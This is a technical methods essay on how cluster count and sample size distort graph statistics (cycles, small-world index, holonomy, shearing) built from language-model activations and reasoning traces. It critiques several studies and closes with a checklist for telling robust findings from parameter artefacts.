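When the mean degree z is fixed, the number of independent cycles in a graph grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes V. For a connected graph with z = 10, it rises from 513 to 1,025 as V goes from 128 to 256. Dividing by V removes most of this growth, but for a connected graph the result is approximately z/2 − 1, so it adds little information beyond the mean degree.

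The number of connected components also tends to grow with V. In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, each node is isolated with probability of about e^(−z), so about V · e^(−z) nodes are isolated. The share of nodes in the largest component is easier to compare, because in a large random graph it depends only on z. It is about 98% for z = 4 and 80% for z = 2.

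Deleting half the edges of such a graph at random therefore cuts the largest component from 98% of the nodes to 80%. A union nearest-neighbour graph differs at first because every node has at least k links, but an edge filter removes that guarantee. If the largest component shrinks after filtering, the researcher has to show that it shrank by more than the loss of edges would explain.

### Clustering, paths and communities

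The clustering coefficient (unrelated to k-means) is the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other, averaged over all nodes. In a random graph of V nodes with an average of z neighbours each, it is about z/(V − 1), the chance that any two nodes are connected. With z = 10, that is 7.9% for 128 nodes and 1% for 1,000.

In a graph based on distances, two centroids that are both close to a third are often close to each other, however many centroids there are. A high clustering coefficient is therefore normal for a cluster graph. If points are evenly spread and each links to all others within a fixed distance, the coefficient is 0.75 on a line, 0.59 on a plane and 0.47 in three dimensions, ignoring points near the border. Its exact value may still be informative, because it falls as the dimension of the data rises.

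The path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs, and the diameter is the longest of these shortest routes. In a random graph, each extra step reaches about z times as many nodes, so the average path length is about ln V / ln z. On a grid in m dimensions, the average is proportional to V^(1/m), the number of nodes along one side. If a filter breaks the graph into pieces, researchers usually average over only the pairs that are still connected. Removing edges can then make the average path shorter.

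Modularity, like the normalised cut, scores a division of a graph into groups, but here a higher score is better. If group g has E_g internal edges and its nodes have d_g links in total, then

Q = Σ_g [E_g/E − (d_g/2E)²]

The second term is the share of edges expected inside the group if the edges were rearranged at random while every node kept the same number of them. Researchers usually report the highest Q they can find. In a large graph with only short edges, dividing the graph into big blocks cuts few edges, so Q is high even if there are no natural groups.

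A square grid shows how these statistics change with size alone. Each node has edges to the 8 nodes around it, and opposite sides of the grid join up, so every node has the same surroundings. The grid has no groups or shortcuts. A larger grid represents a finer clustering of the same evenly covered surface.

| Statistic | 12 × 12 grid | 24 × 24 grid | 36 × 36 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 144 | 576 | 1,296 |
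| Mean degree | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Independent cycles | 433 | 1,729 | 3,889 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Path length | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Diameter | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Modularity, with equal square blocks | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Small-world index | 4.5 | 11.7 | 19.9 |

Only the mean degree, which the researcher sets, and the clustering coefficient stay the same.

### Why the small-world index grows

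In a small-world graph, nodes have tightly linked neighbourhoods, as in a grid, but a few shortcuts keep every pair of nodes only a few steps apart, as in a random graph. The small-world index combines the two properties:

S = (clustering / random clustering) / (path length / random path length)

The random-graph values are z/(V − 1) and ln V / ln z, as above. By a common rule, a graph is small-world if S is above 1.

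For the 12 × 12 grid, the clustering coefficient is 7.7 times that of a random graph and the path length is 1.7 times as long, so the index S is 4.5. For the 36 × 36 grid, the ratios are 69 and 3.5, and S is 19.9. The larger grid is less like a small world, because its paths are longer relative to those of a random graph. Its S is higher only because the random graph's clustering coefficient, the denominator of the clustering ratio, is so much lower at that size.

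The same reasoning works for a grid-like graph in m dimensions with a fixed mean degree. The clustering coefficient stays constant while its random value falls as 1/V, so the first ratio grows in proportion to V. The second grows as V^(1/m) / ln V. Dividing the first by the second gives

S ∝ V^(1 − 1/m) · ln V

Going from 64 to 256 clusters therefore multiplies S by about 1.3 if m = 1, by 2.7 if m = 2 and by 3.4 if m = 3.

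For activations, the rough estimates of m were between 21 and 28. A 21-dimensional grid with only two nodes along each side has about two million nodes, so the formula can't describe a graph with a few hundred clusters. Paths in a graph of that size are probably only a few steps long, much as in a random graph. S would then grow almost in proportion to V, as long as the clustering coefficient didn't fall.

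### The same problem in brain networks

Brain researchers faced this problem earlier. They divide the brain into regions, treat each region as a node, and link two regions if nerve fibres connect them or if their activity rises and falls together. The number of regions, like the number of clusters, is partly the researcher's choice.

van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, simulated random graphs, ring-shaped lattices and small-world graphs made by randomly redirecting 10% of a lattice's links. In the small-world graphs, S grew linearly with the number of nodes at a fixed mean degree. Dividing by the random values, which is supposed to make graphs of different sizes comparable, made matters worse for the clustering coefficient, because the coefficient itself hardly depended on size.

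They also calculated S for one set of anatomical brain data at two resolutions and got 7.84 with 998 regions and 1.84 with 66. To test whether size could explain this gap of 6.0, they fitted the small-world model to each graph and used each fit to simulate 2,000 graphs of each size. The gap was outside the range that size alone produced in the simulations. The estimated share of redirected links also differed between the two fits (27% for the large graph and 13% for the small one), so merging regions may have changed the structure of the graph, or the model may not suit brain networks.

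Whether a network counts as small-world is more stable across resolutions than its small-world index. Fornito, Zalesky and Bullmore (2010), in *Network Scaling Effects in Graph Analytic Studies of Human Resting-State fMRI Data*, analysed brain scans of 30 healthy volunteers at seven resolutions, from 84 regions to 4,320. Whether the networks counted as small-world did not depend on the resolution, but their path length, clustering coefficient and small-world index varied considerably. The differences between individuals also varied with resolution, so a contrast between two people at one resolution may not hold at another.

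But the stable answer isn't very informative either, since the plain grid also has S above 1 at all three sizes. Lacy and Robinson (2020), in *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures*, found that a simple model in which connections depend on distance reproduces the published statistics of brain networks, and how these change with the division into regions and the threshold for an edge. In this model, a network of regions can look like a small world even if the finer network is not one. Edges in a cluster graph of activations also depend on distance, by construction, so we should expect S above 1.

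Van Wijk and colleagues reviewed several ways to correct for size and density, and found problems with all of them:

| Correction | Problem |
|---|---|
| Give every graph the same number of nodes and mean degree | Can force weak links into one graph and strong links out of another |
| Give every graph the same share of its possible edges | Has a similar drawback, and some statistics still depend on size |
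| Divide by the values for random graphs | Can increase the effect of size on clustering and S |
| Place each value on a scale from random graph to lattice | Path length still depends on size, and the graph must lie between the two |
| Estimate the effect of density by deleting edges at random | Makes the graph itself more random |
| Compare the difference with simulations from a model | Nobody knows the right model |

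Keeping the share of possible edges constant helps when comparing clustering coefficients and path lengths. In a cluster graph, this means raising the number of neighbours k in proportion to the number of clusters C, for instance from 10 to 20 when C goes from 128 to 256. If the centroids are evenly spread, each centroid's links then reach about as far as before. This correction works much less well for loop counts. If the two graphs are connected and have mean degrees of 10 and 20, the number of independent cycles rises from 513 to 2,305.

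Using the same C and k for every model avoids the problem only if the edge filter also leaves graphs of similar size. If it doesn't, the researcher can adjust the filter until the mean degrees match, and check whether the result holds with and without the adjustment. Van Wijk and colleagues recommend this kind of check for brain data.

### Cycles in a model's reasoning

Two models can also produce graphs of different sizes because one writes longer answers. Minegishi and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They treated each line of an answer as a step and averaged the activations over that line's tokens. K-means then grouped the steps from all questions in a data set into 200 clusters. Each question has its own graph, whose edges follow the order of the steps.

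The questions came from three sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 and AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school students). Minegishi and colleagues counted a cycle when an answer left a cluster and later returned to it. The reasoning model's answers contained a cycle more often at every layer the team examined, and the share of answers with a cycle rose with the difficulty of the questions. The reasoning model's graphs also had larger diameters and a small-world index about six times as high.

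Their cycle count, which averaged about five per answer for the reasoning model, is the number of returns to a single cluster, not the number of independent cycles. An answer that visits clusters a, b, a, b, a, c and a returns to a three times, but its graph has no independent cycles because its only edges are a–b and a–c.

Reasoning models tend to write more steps, which gives them more chances to return to a cluster they have already visited. Suppose each step moves to a random cluster other than the current one. The chance of at least one return reaches a half after about 10 steps with 50 clusters, 13 with 100, and 18 with 200. Real answers don't move at random, but returns should still become more likely with more steps and less likely with more clusters.

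Minegishi and colleagues varied the number of clusters for one result, the share of GSM8K answers with a cycle. Reducing the number from 200 to 100 and 50 raised the share, as the calculation predicts, and the reasoning model had the higher share each time. The ordering of the two models therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of 200. However, a difference in answer length would produce the same ordering at all three values. Comparing answers with equal numbers of steps would be a more direct test, but the paper does not do this. It also does not repeat the sweep for the diameter or the small-world index.

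The diameter also tends to grow with the length of the answer. If an answer never returns to a cluster, its graph is a chain, and the diameter is the length of the whole chain. In the paper, this length is the sum of the distances between centroids, so the diameter also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation would double the diameter without changing any edges. Activation norms usually grow from one layer to the next, which may explain part of the increase in diameter with depth that the paper interprets as broader exploration. Comparisons between models of different sizes have the same weakness.

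The small-world result depends on the cycles. A chain has no triangles, so its clustering coefficient and its S are both zero. S can be positive only if the answer returns to a cluster. V is the number of clusters the answer visits, not 200, so an answer that visits more clusters has a lower random clustering value, which raises S.

S also depends on the scale of the activations, because the code printed with the paper measures the path length in activation distance but the random path length in steps. Doubling every activation would therefore halve S. This matters less when comparing a base model with its trained version at the same layer, if their activations have similar magnitudes, than when comparing layers or models of different sizes.

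The reasoning model may still return to kinds of step it has already used more often than the base model does. For example, one of its clusters contains steps that begin with "Wait" and then check or correct earlier work. Cutting the longer answers to the same number of steps as the shorter ones would show how much of the difference remains.

Models with more cycles aren't always more accurate. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had a cycle in every AIME answer but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter one. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that some of its cycles came from switching between languages.

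They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked examples. The version that led to better accuracy also led to larger diameters, and they propose using such graph statistics to judge training data. This would be useful if diameter predicted more than answer length does, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

### The same statistics with different nodes

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, applied the same graph statistics to answers from eight models on 180 AIME problems. They split each answer into steps, used a separate sentence-embedding model to turn the text of each step into a vector, and clustered those vectors to get the graph's nodes. The graphs therefore describe the text the models wrote, not their activations.

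They clustered each answer separately, with C equal to 200 or the number of steps, whichever was smaller. If an answer has at most 200 steps and none of them repeats, every step is its own cluster, so the graph is a chain with no cycles and an S of zero. If the answer has more than 200 steps, at least two must share a cluster, and the algorithm records a cycle even if those two steps are next to each other. Unless an answer repeats a step exactly, the algorithm therefore records a cycle if and only if the answer has more than 200 steps.

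Tan and colleagues tested how well the statistics predict an answer's similarity to an expert's solution. Six graph statistics explained 6.4% of the variance on average, and 28 topological statistics, which track how pieces and loops appear and disappear as the linking distance grows, explained 23.6%. Because some of the 28 duplicate others, only 25 are independent. Even 25 random predictors would explain about 14% of the variance in 180 answers. After the usual adjustment for the number of predictors, the graph statistics explain 3.2% and the topological statistics 11.2%. The topological statistics still do better, but the rule for choosing C leaves little information in the graph statistics for most answers of up to 200 steps.

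They also tried to predict the graph statistics from the topological ones, which include a count that normally equals the number of steps. With the other topological statistics held fixed, the small-world index was about 1.9 higher for every 100 additional steps. Many of the predictors overlap heavily, so this figure may not isolate the effect of the number of steps, but it's consistent with the way the graphs are built.

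In Tan and colleagues' combined data, answers with a cycle were slightly less similar to the expert's solution, with the other graph statistics held fixed. Minegishi and colleagues found a link between cycles and accuracy, but the two results need not conflict because the studies measured different outcomes. Their cycles also differed: Minegishi and colleagues counted returns to one of 200 clusters shared by all the answers, while the cycles in Tan and colleagues' data mostly identify the answers with more than 200 steps.

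## Do the atlas's stable averages describe the model?

Javidnia rebuilt the Llama atlas in two sweeps at layer 16. The first combined 64, 128 or 256 clusters with 16 or 32 directions per cluster, which gave six runs. The second used 4, 6 or 8 neighbours, with 128 clusters and 32 directions. The mean holonomy score was 0.554 at the main settings of 128 clusters, 32 directions and 6 neighbours, and it stayed between 0.537 and 0.582 in all the runs. Javidnia takes this as evidence that the disagreement around loops comes from the representation rather than the settings. That would follow if the settings could have changed the average and every run had measured the same thing, but there are reasons to doubt both.

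### Checks that could not fail

Some of the results that were the same in every run, including the tree check, are guaranteed by the mathematics. A spanning tree is a set of edges that joins all the clusters of a connected graph without closing a loop, so exactly one path leads from a chosen root to each other cluster. Each edge has an orthogonal matrix that describes the mismatch between its two ends. If we re-express each cluster's coordinates using the product of the matrices along its path, every matrix on the tree becomes the identity matrix. Javidnia measured a remaining difference from the identity of about 0.00002, which is rounding error.

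Salahshour (2026) proves in *What a collective can hold in common* that this works on any spanning tree, for any reversible, length-preserving matrices. That paper is about groups of animals or people who each represent the world in their own way, so the result doesn't depend on anything in a language model. Javidnia also checked the edges outside the tree, each of which closes one loop. That check is certain to succeed too, because after the change of coordinates the edge's matrix equals that loop's holonomy by algebra. Both checks show that the code does the algebra correctly, and both also succeed when random directions replace the principal components.

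The paper's "certified" lower bounds, on interference between features and on the mismatch caused by shearing, are theorems too. The paper says a cluster is jammed when it has more active features than there are directions that matter to the model's predictions. Javidnia picks a set of features in a cluster that all interact at least weakly, and calculates the least interference they could have. If n unit vectors lie in q dimensions, with n larger than q, they can't all be at right angles, and their squared cosines must add up to at least n²/q − n over all ordered pairs. With 40 vectors in 32 dimensions, that is at least 10. The paper reports no violations of the resulting bound for any seed, layer or model, but a violation would have meant a coding error. The same is true of the lower bound on the mismatch caused by shearing.

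The number of clusters with a positive bound could have changed as C varied, but it stayed between 35 and 38 out of the 40 clusters tested. The jamming calculation, however, never uses the local dimension r or the neighbour count k, so the six runs with different C and r contain only three jamming results, each reported twice, and the three runs with different k contain only one. Javidnia points out that this repetition follows from the method. It confirms that the later stages don't interfere with the jamming stage, but it isn't evidence that jamming is robust to r or k.

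The fact that holonomy was above zero in every run is also uninformative, and only the size of the score can be informative. Salahshour calculates how often every loop in a graph would close perfectly if each edge's matrix were chosen independently at random from a finite mathematical group. With only two options per edge and 84 independent loops, the chance is 1 in 2⁸⁴, or about 1 in 2 × 10²⁵. Matrices fitted to real activations always contain some noise, so their loops will never close exactly.

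### Too few activations for 256 clusters

Each edge needs 256 activations of its own, so the sample of 200,000 activations can support at most 781 usable edges. With C = 256 and k = 6 there are 1,188 candidate edges, so at least 407 had to fail the filter, whatever Llama's activations look like. The paper doesn't mention this limit, which follows from its published settings.

The actual losses were much larger. At C = 256, only 171 of the 1,188 candidate edges (14%) were usable, compared with 33% at C = 128 and 46% at C = 64. The largest connected component contained 99 of the 256 clusters (39%), compared with 90 of 128 (70%) and 55 of 64 (86%) in the coarser atlases.

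The finest atlas was more fragmented than the published numbers of connected components (2, 7 and 28) suggest. Its largest component has 121 edges, which leaves 50 for the other 27 components. With 50 edges, those components can contain at most 77 clusters, but 157 of the 256 clusters lie outside the largest component. So at least 80 clusters had no usable edge, and the published count must leave them out.

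The stable average therefore describes different parts of the activation space in different runs. At C = 64 it covers 85 loops that run through most of the atlas, and at C = 256 it covers 23 loops in the minority of clusters that kept enough data along their borders. An average of 23 loops is also imprecise. Javidnia also recomputed the scores of some individual loops on resampled activations, and these scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1 from loop to loop, so the average has a standard error of at least 0.02. A real change of about 0.05 between the coarsest and finest atlas could easily have gone unnoticed. Javidnia notes that the finest atlas has far fewer loops and calls this expected.

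Small overlap sets also push the scores up. For one loop, the average score over resamples fell from 0.486 with 256 activations per edge to 0.445 with 4,000. For another, it fell from 0.568 to 0.530. Each drop is about 0.04, as large as the range of mean holonomy across the six combinations of C and r. The paper concludes that the scores settle after about 512 activations, and their averages do level off. But the scatter between resamples for the first loop only fell from 0.030 to 0.029, when sixteen times as much data should have cut it to about a quarter. Perhaps some edge in the loop had few activations, so the resamples couldn't grow much. In that case, the levelling-off wouldn't show that the score had converged.

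Median shearing fell as C grew, from 0.245 to 0.186 with r = 16 and from 0.218 to 0.193 with r = 32. The smaller overlap sets at larger C should have raised it, so the lack of data probably didn't cause the fall. Neighbouring clusters seem to match better in a finer atlas, at least where there are enough activations to tell.

### Why changing k tested so little

The sweep over k kept the centroids fixed, so each graph contains all the edges of the graphs at smaller k, even after filtering. All 177 usable edges at k = 4 are among the 200 at k = 8. Doubling k added 392 candidate edges, of which only 23 were usable.

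The median shearing score could therefore hardly change. The shearing analysis drops a few more edges, and its edge count rises from 170 to 191. Even if all 21 extra edges had very high scores, the median would move up by only about ten places in the ranking. It rose from 0.203 to 0.208. Nearly the same numbers went into all three medians, although Javidnia calls their stability "a strong robustness result".

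Mean holonomy changed more, from 0.554 at k = 6 to 0.582 at k = 8. The largest component has the same 90 clusters in both runs, but its independent loops increase from 84 to 92. If the program had kept the same spanning tree, the 84 old loops would still be there, and the eight new ones would need an average score of about 0.88 to raise the mean that far, close to the highest score of any single loop, 0.92. It seems more likely that the program built a different tree, which would give a different set of loops and so a different average. The paper does not test the effect of the choice of tree. If the change of tree caused the rise, it moved the average by more than half the range of the whole sweep.

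Another test varied λ, a penalty that keeps the fitted maps between clusters from becoming extreme. Making λ a hundred times larger changed mean holonomy by 0.00003, probably because the penalty was too weak to matter at any of the three values tested. A better test would have included values large enough to alter the maps.

### What a score of 0.554 means

To interpret the holonomy score we need to know what chance would produce. If H is the matrix for a complete loop and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries, the formula for the distance between two orthogonal matrices gives

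score² = 1 − tr(H)/r

Here tr(H)/r is the average cosine between a direction and itself after being carried round the loop. If every direction comes back unchanged, the average cosine is 1 and the score is 0. A random rotation sends each direction to an unrelated one, so the average cosine is near 0 and the score is about 1. The score reaches its maximum of √2 when every direction is reversed. About half of all random rotations exceed the paper's stated maximum of 1. The usual score of 0.554 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.69.

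The results of Javidnia's random-bases test closely match this calculation. The test keeps the activations, the clusters and the graph, but replaces the 32 principal components of each cluster with 32 random directions at right angles to one another. Mean holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002, and the highest score was 1.045, above the paper's ceiling. For random rotations with r = 32, scores vary by about 0.016 around 1, so the highest of 84 should be about 1.04. Median shearing rose from 0.206 to 0.644, not far below the 0.71 that unrelated matrices would give.

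So the low scores do depend on the principal components, and not just any set of directions would have produced them. I don't think the comparison shows much else, because random directions are such a weak baseline. If every activation near a border were a combination of the first cluster's directions, the two maps that shearing compares would be the same (apart from the effect of λ) and shearing would be zero. Shearing grows when those directions miss variation that the second cluster's directions capture. Thirty-two random directions in a space of 3,072 miss almost all of the variation. Principal components should give lower shearing than random ones on any data that vary much more in some directions than in others, including a single bell-shaped cloud with no clusters.

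The comparison with random bases also doesn't support Javidnia's main claim, that directions fail to match up around loops. The claim requires 0.554 to be high, but the comparison shows that it is low relative to chance. To find out whether it is high, we would need to analyse data whose loops should close, using the same sample sizes, and the paper doesn't include this test.

A result in Salahshour offers a partial substitute. The error in a loop's matrix can't exceed the sum of the errors on its edges, so a loop that is further from the identity than that sum must have real holonomy. For a loop with four edges and a score of 0.554, each edge's matrix would have to be accurate to within about 0.10 on the shearing scale. The resamples of a single edge give some idea of the actual accuracy. For the edge whose score fell from 0.074 to 0.040, the published averages closely follow

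shearing² = 0.0012 + 1.08/n

where n is the number of activations. The second term is noise, and it amounts to an error of about 0.065 with 256 activations and 0.03 with 1,000. If all edges were this accurate, a typical loop would pass. But this edge had already passed the optional quality filter and has one of the lowest scores in the atlas, so others are probably less accurate. My reading, for what a one-edge extrapolation is worth, would be that typical holonomy is more than sampling noise, though nobody has established this.

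### Seeds and the edge filter

Javidnia repeated the later stages of the analysis with five random seeds. Mean holonomy stayed between 0.545 and 0.558, and median shearing between 0.203 and 0.210. The random choices in fitting the local directions and the maps between clusters therefore have little effect on the averages. All five runs used the same activations, centroids and graph, so the largest component had to have 90 clusters and 84 loops every time. The runs didn't vary the starting centroids of k-means or the choice of text, as Javidnia acknowledges.

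The optional edge filter changes mean holonomy more than C, r and k do. As the threshold for shrinkage rises from 0 to 0.02, mean holonomy falls from 0.554 to 0.456 and the number of loops falls from 84 to 17. Javidnia suggests that badly determined edges inflate the score. This is plausible, because the polar factor is unstable when a direction has nearly vanished. Only 17 loops are left, however, so some of the drop may also come from which loops happened to remain.

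Even the strictest threshold is lenient, since it accepts an edge that shrinks a direction to a fiftieth of its length. A stricter threshold might lower the average further, but it would soon leave no loops to average. The unfiltered score of 0.554 is probably too high, and the published data don't show by how much.

### How much holonomy adds to shearing

The paper presents shearing and holonomy as separate obstacles to a single global description of the model. Their averages turn out to be closely related. If an edge has shearing score s, the average cosine for its mismatch matrix is 1 − 2s². Suppose the mismatches on different edges of a loop have nothing to do with one another. The average cosines then multiply, and a loop of L edges has roughly

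holonomy² = 1 − (1 − 2s²)^L

At layer 16 the median shearing is 0.206, which gives a cosine of 0.915 per edge. Over four edges the cosine falls to 0.70, which gives a holonomy score of 0.55, almost exactly the reported average. The paper doesn't give its loop lengths, so four is just the length that fits this average. The table uses the same length for the other layers and models, all with C = 128, r = 32 and k = 6.

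| Model and layer | Clusters in largest component | Independent loops | Median shearing | Holonomy calculated from shearing | Holonomy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 4 | 40 | 24 | 0.262 | 0.67 | 0.668 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 95 | 76 | 0.214 | 0.56 | 0.578 |
| Llama, layer 12 | 70 | 101 | 0.162 | 0.44 | 0.430 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 90 | 84 | 0.206 | 0.55 | 0.554 |
| Llama, layer 20 | 81 | 85 | 0.208 | 0.55 | 0.607 |
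| Llama, layer 24 | 51 | 80 | 0.225 | 0.59 | 0.588 |
| Qwen, layer 16 | 78 | 61 | 0.239 | 0.62 | 0.690 |
| Gemma, layer 16 | 106 | 80 | 0.173 | 0.47 | 0.546 |

For five of the six Llama layers, the calculation is within 0.015 of the reported value. The reported values for layer 20, Qwen and Gemma are higher than calculated, as they would be if their loops had five or six edges. The calculation uses one median per run instead of the edges of each loop, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The agreement still suggests that mean holonomy mostly reflects typical shearing and the length of the loops. Both measures dip at layer 12, which Javidnia takes as mutual support, but if one measure largely determines the other, the two dips are roughly one piece of evidence.

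The formula also suggests why mean holonomy barely changed with C. Better matching and longer loops may have happened to cancel out. If every loop had four edges, the fall in shearing from C = 64 to C = 256 would lower holonomy from 0.63 to 0.50 for r = 16, and from 0.57 to 0.52 for r = 32. But loops tend to be longer in a sparser graph, and the largest component has about 1.5 independent loops per cluster at C = 64 and only 0.23 at C = 256. The reported scores fit loops of three to four edges in the coarsest atlas and four to five in the finest. A larger sample would keep more edges at C = 256 and shorten the loops, so mean holonomy should then fall.

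A more serious problem gives a reason to expect unrelated mismatches. As printed, the matrix for an edge from u to v applies the fitted map from u to v and then the inverse of the map computed from the two sets of directions, so it starts and ends in u's coordinates. The matrix for the next edge, from v to w, starts and ends in v's coordinates. Multiplying the two matrices treats u's first component as if it were v's first component, u's second as v's second, and so on, although nothing connects them.

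The holonomy score can change even when the activations and the patches stay the same. For example, a loop could have three clusters with two directions each, where the first edge's mismatch is a rotation by 30°, the second's is a rotation by −30°, and the third edge has none. The product is the identity, so the score is 0. The sign of each component is an arbitrary choice in principal component analysis. Reversing the sign of the second cluster's second component turns the −30° rotation into a +30° rotation in the new coordinates, while the first edge's matrix stays the same. The product is then a rotation by 60°, and the score is 0.71.

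The paper proves that holonomy doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the proof assumes matrices that convert one cluster's coordinates into another's, and the matrices in the printed algorithm don't do this. The code may differ from the printed algorithm. If it doesn't, individual loop scores mean very little, and the averages are stable mainly because shearing, which doesn't have this problem, is fairly stable. Reversing the signs of some coordinates at random and recomputing the scores would show whether the code has the problem, without requiring new activations. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, whose loops run through inputs instead of clusters, designed their measure not to depend on the choice of coordinates.

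### Which differences exceed the effect of the settings

At layer 16 of Llama, mean holonomy ranged from 0.537 to 0.582 as C, r and k changed. Layer 4 (0.668) and Qwen (0.690) are well above this range, and layer 12 (0.430) is well below it. Layer 20 is slightly above it, and layer 24 is barely above it. Layer 8 and Gemma are inside it, so the atlas is not good evidence that Gemma's loops differ from Llama's.

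Shearing ranges from 0.186 to 0.245 across the settings. Layers 4 and 12 again fall outside this range, on opposite sides. Qwen, at 0.239, is inside it, and Gemma, at 0.173, is slightly below it.

The contrast between layers 4 and 12 therefore looks the most solid, since it appears in both measures and is much larger than any change the settings caused at layer 16. But Javidnia ran the sweeps only at layer 16 of Llama. The settings might matter more at layer 4, where the average comes from 24 loops among 40 of the 128 clusters. They might also shift the averages of two layers in opposite directions. Repeating the comparison at C = 64 and C = 256 would give much stronger evidence than assuming that the range found at layer 16 applies to layers 4 and 12.

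Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of layer. Javidnia used layer 16 in all three models, but Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 and Gemma 2 2B has 26. Layer 16 is a little over halfway through Llama and less than halfway through Qwen. Llama's layer 12 is at about the same relative depth as Qwen's layer 16, and it has the lowest holonomy of the six. Matching the layers by relative depth would nearly double the gap between Llama and Qwen, from 0.136 to 0.260.

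Some of Qwen's high score could also be noise. The paper reports the ratio of each edge's actual mismatch to its guaranteed minimum, which reaches about 400 in Llama and over 5 million in Qwen. A ratio that large means that the activations on some edge hardly vary along at least one of the 32 directions. The data then barely constrain how to match that direction, but the polar factor matches it anyway. Applying the edge filter to Qwen would show how much of the difference remains, but the paper gives filtered results only for Llama.

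The least stable result is the correlation between how jammed a cluster is, as measured by the paper's jamming index, and how much its features interfere with one another. At layer 16 it is 0.634 in Llama, 0.026 in Qwen and −0.080 in Gemma. The gaps between Llama and the other two are too large to be chance, even with only 40 clusters per model. Within Llama, however, the correlation ranges from 0.806 at layer 8 to 0.073 at layer 24, and at layer 16 it drops to 0.376 when C rises to 256. Llama's correlation at layer 24 is close to those of Qwen and Gemma at layer 16, so the gaps may well reflect differences between layers rather than models.

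### Stated limits and later work

Javidnia is fairly open about the limits of the atlas. The shearing score depends on one way of matching directions, and others might give different results. The maps between clusters are linear, which may be too simple for some kinds of text. Nonzero holonomy doesn't prove that the underlying space of activations is twisted. The robustness tests cover only moderate changes, and no experiment connects the scores to the model's performance on a task. Javidnia concludes that the atlas is "robust in kind" but that the sizes of its scores vary.

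No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026, although Javidnia has released the code. Only one later paper, by Salahshour, appears to cite the atlas. Salahshour lists it among studies of loops in learned representations but doesn't test it.

The missing link between holonomy and performance matters because a network can have holonomy without benefiting from it. Grover and Bourgerie (2026), in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, studied small networks that learn a rotation for every edge of an input graph. Holonomy is part of these networks' computation, whereas the researcher fits the atlas's matrices afterwards. They trained the networks to count triangles and measured the average angle by which the rotations failed to cancel around a triangle. This angle rose from 0.02 radians after training on 30 graphs to 0.78 after training on 3,000.

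They then replaced the rotations in the trained networks without retraining. One replacement made every loop close, another shuffled the learned rotations among the edges, and a third removed rotation altogether. In networks trained on 1,000 graphs, each replacement raised the mean squared error by 1.5 to 2.0, on a scale where always guessing the average count gives an error of about 1. The networks clearly relied on their learned rotations. But shuffling, which leaves the loops open, raised the error about as much as closing them, so the experiment doesn't show that holonomy is the reason.

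Networks trained without any rotations could count triangles even better. Networks with more holonomy were not more accurate, and they didn't reliably lose more accuracy when Grover and Bourgerie closed the networks' loops. On graphs where every node had six edges, training changed the holonomy even though the networks never learned to count triangles.

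## How can a robust finding be told from a parameter artefact?

A finding is robust if it holds under other reasonable settings and on new data, and disappears in a null model that lacks the structure it describes. Both conditions are necessary, because a statistic that algebra fixes in advance holds at every setting, and an artefact of one setting can still disappear in the null model.

A researcher can check both conditions in eight steps:

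1. State the claim as a contrast or an ordering, because absolute values shift with the settings.
2. Set aside any statistic that algebra or counting fixes in advance, because random numbers would give the same result.
3. Cluster again at every setting, with new starting centroids and new text, because one lucky clustering can affect everything that follows.
4. Increase the sample in proportion to the number of clusters C, so that a change in C isn't also a change in the amount of data per cluster.
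5. Run null models at every setting, because the settings also affect what chance produces.
6. Compare the effect with its spread across settings.
7. Publish the result for every setting, so that readers can see where the claim fails.
8. Test the claim outside the graph, because every statistic of a graph depends on the same clusters.

### Stable across seeds, unstable across settings

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, studied 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. They built a graph for each feature. Its nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and its edges join tokens that appear together there at least three times. They compared the graphs with a variant of the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which rates two graphs as similar if their nodes have similar surroundings,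 and then used k-means to sort the features into 10 clusters.

To check the clusters, they labelled every feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, by the most common type among its top tokens. Symbolic tokens consist mainly of punctuation, digits or spaces. The purity of a clustering is the share of features whose label is the most common one in their cluster.

Purity varied little when k-means was repeated with ten random seeds, with a mean of 0.757 and a standard deviation of 0.0019. It varied much more across 12 combinations of three settings: the size of the text window around each strong activation, the number of tokens per graph, and the minimum count for an edge. Across these combinations, purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.051, about 27 times that across seeds.

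The seeds affected only the last step of the analysis. The features, graphs and similarity scores were the same in all ten runs, so stability across seeds isn't evidence that the results would hold under different parameters.

Purity is also a poor measure here because it can't fall below the share of symbolic features, which is 0.754 in two of the paper's comparisons. The most common label in each cluster covers at least as many members as "symbolic" does, and purity is at its minimum when "symbolic" is the most common label in every cluster. The default clustering scores only 0.003 to 0.006 above this minimum, or roughly 6 to 12 features out of 2,048. Purity therefore has little room to fall below its mean, so a small spread across seeds isn't surprising.

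The floor can also change between settings, because the labels come from each feature's top tokens, which depend on the window and the number of tokens per graph. A purity of 0.655 is possible only if fewer features counted as symbolic at that setting. If the 2,048 features stayed the same, at least 200 of them must have lost the label "symbolic". So the wide range in purity may come largely from the labels rather than the clusters. Subtracting the floor from the purity at each setting would show how much of the range comes from the labels.

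When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed all the edges from the graphs, purity fell only from 0.757 to 0.754, which is the floor. But the clusters changed almost completely, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.088 between old and new. Overall purity therefore can't show whether the edges matter.

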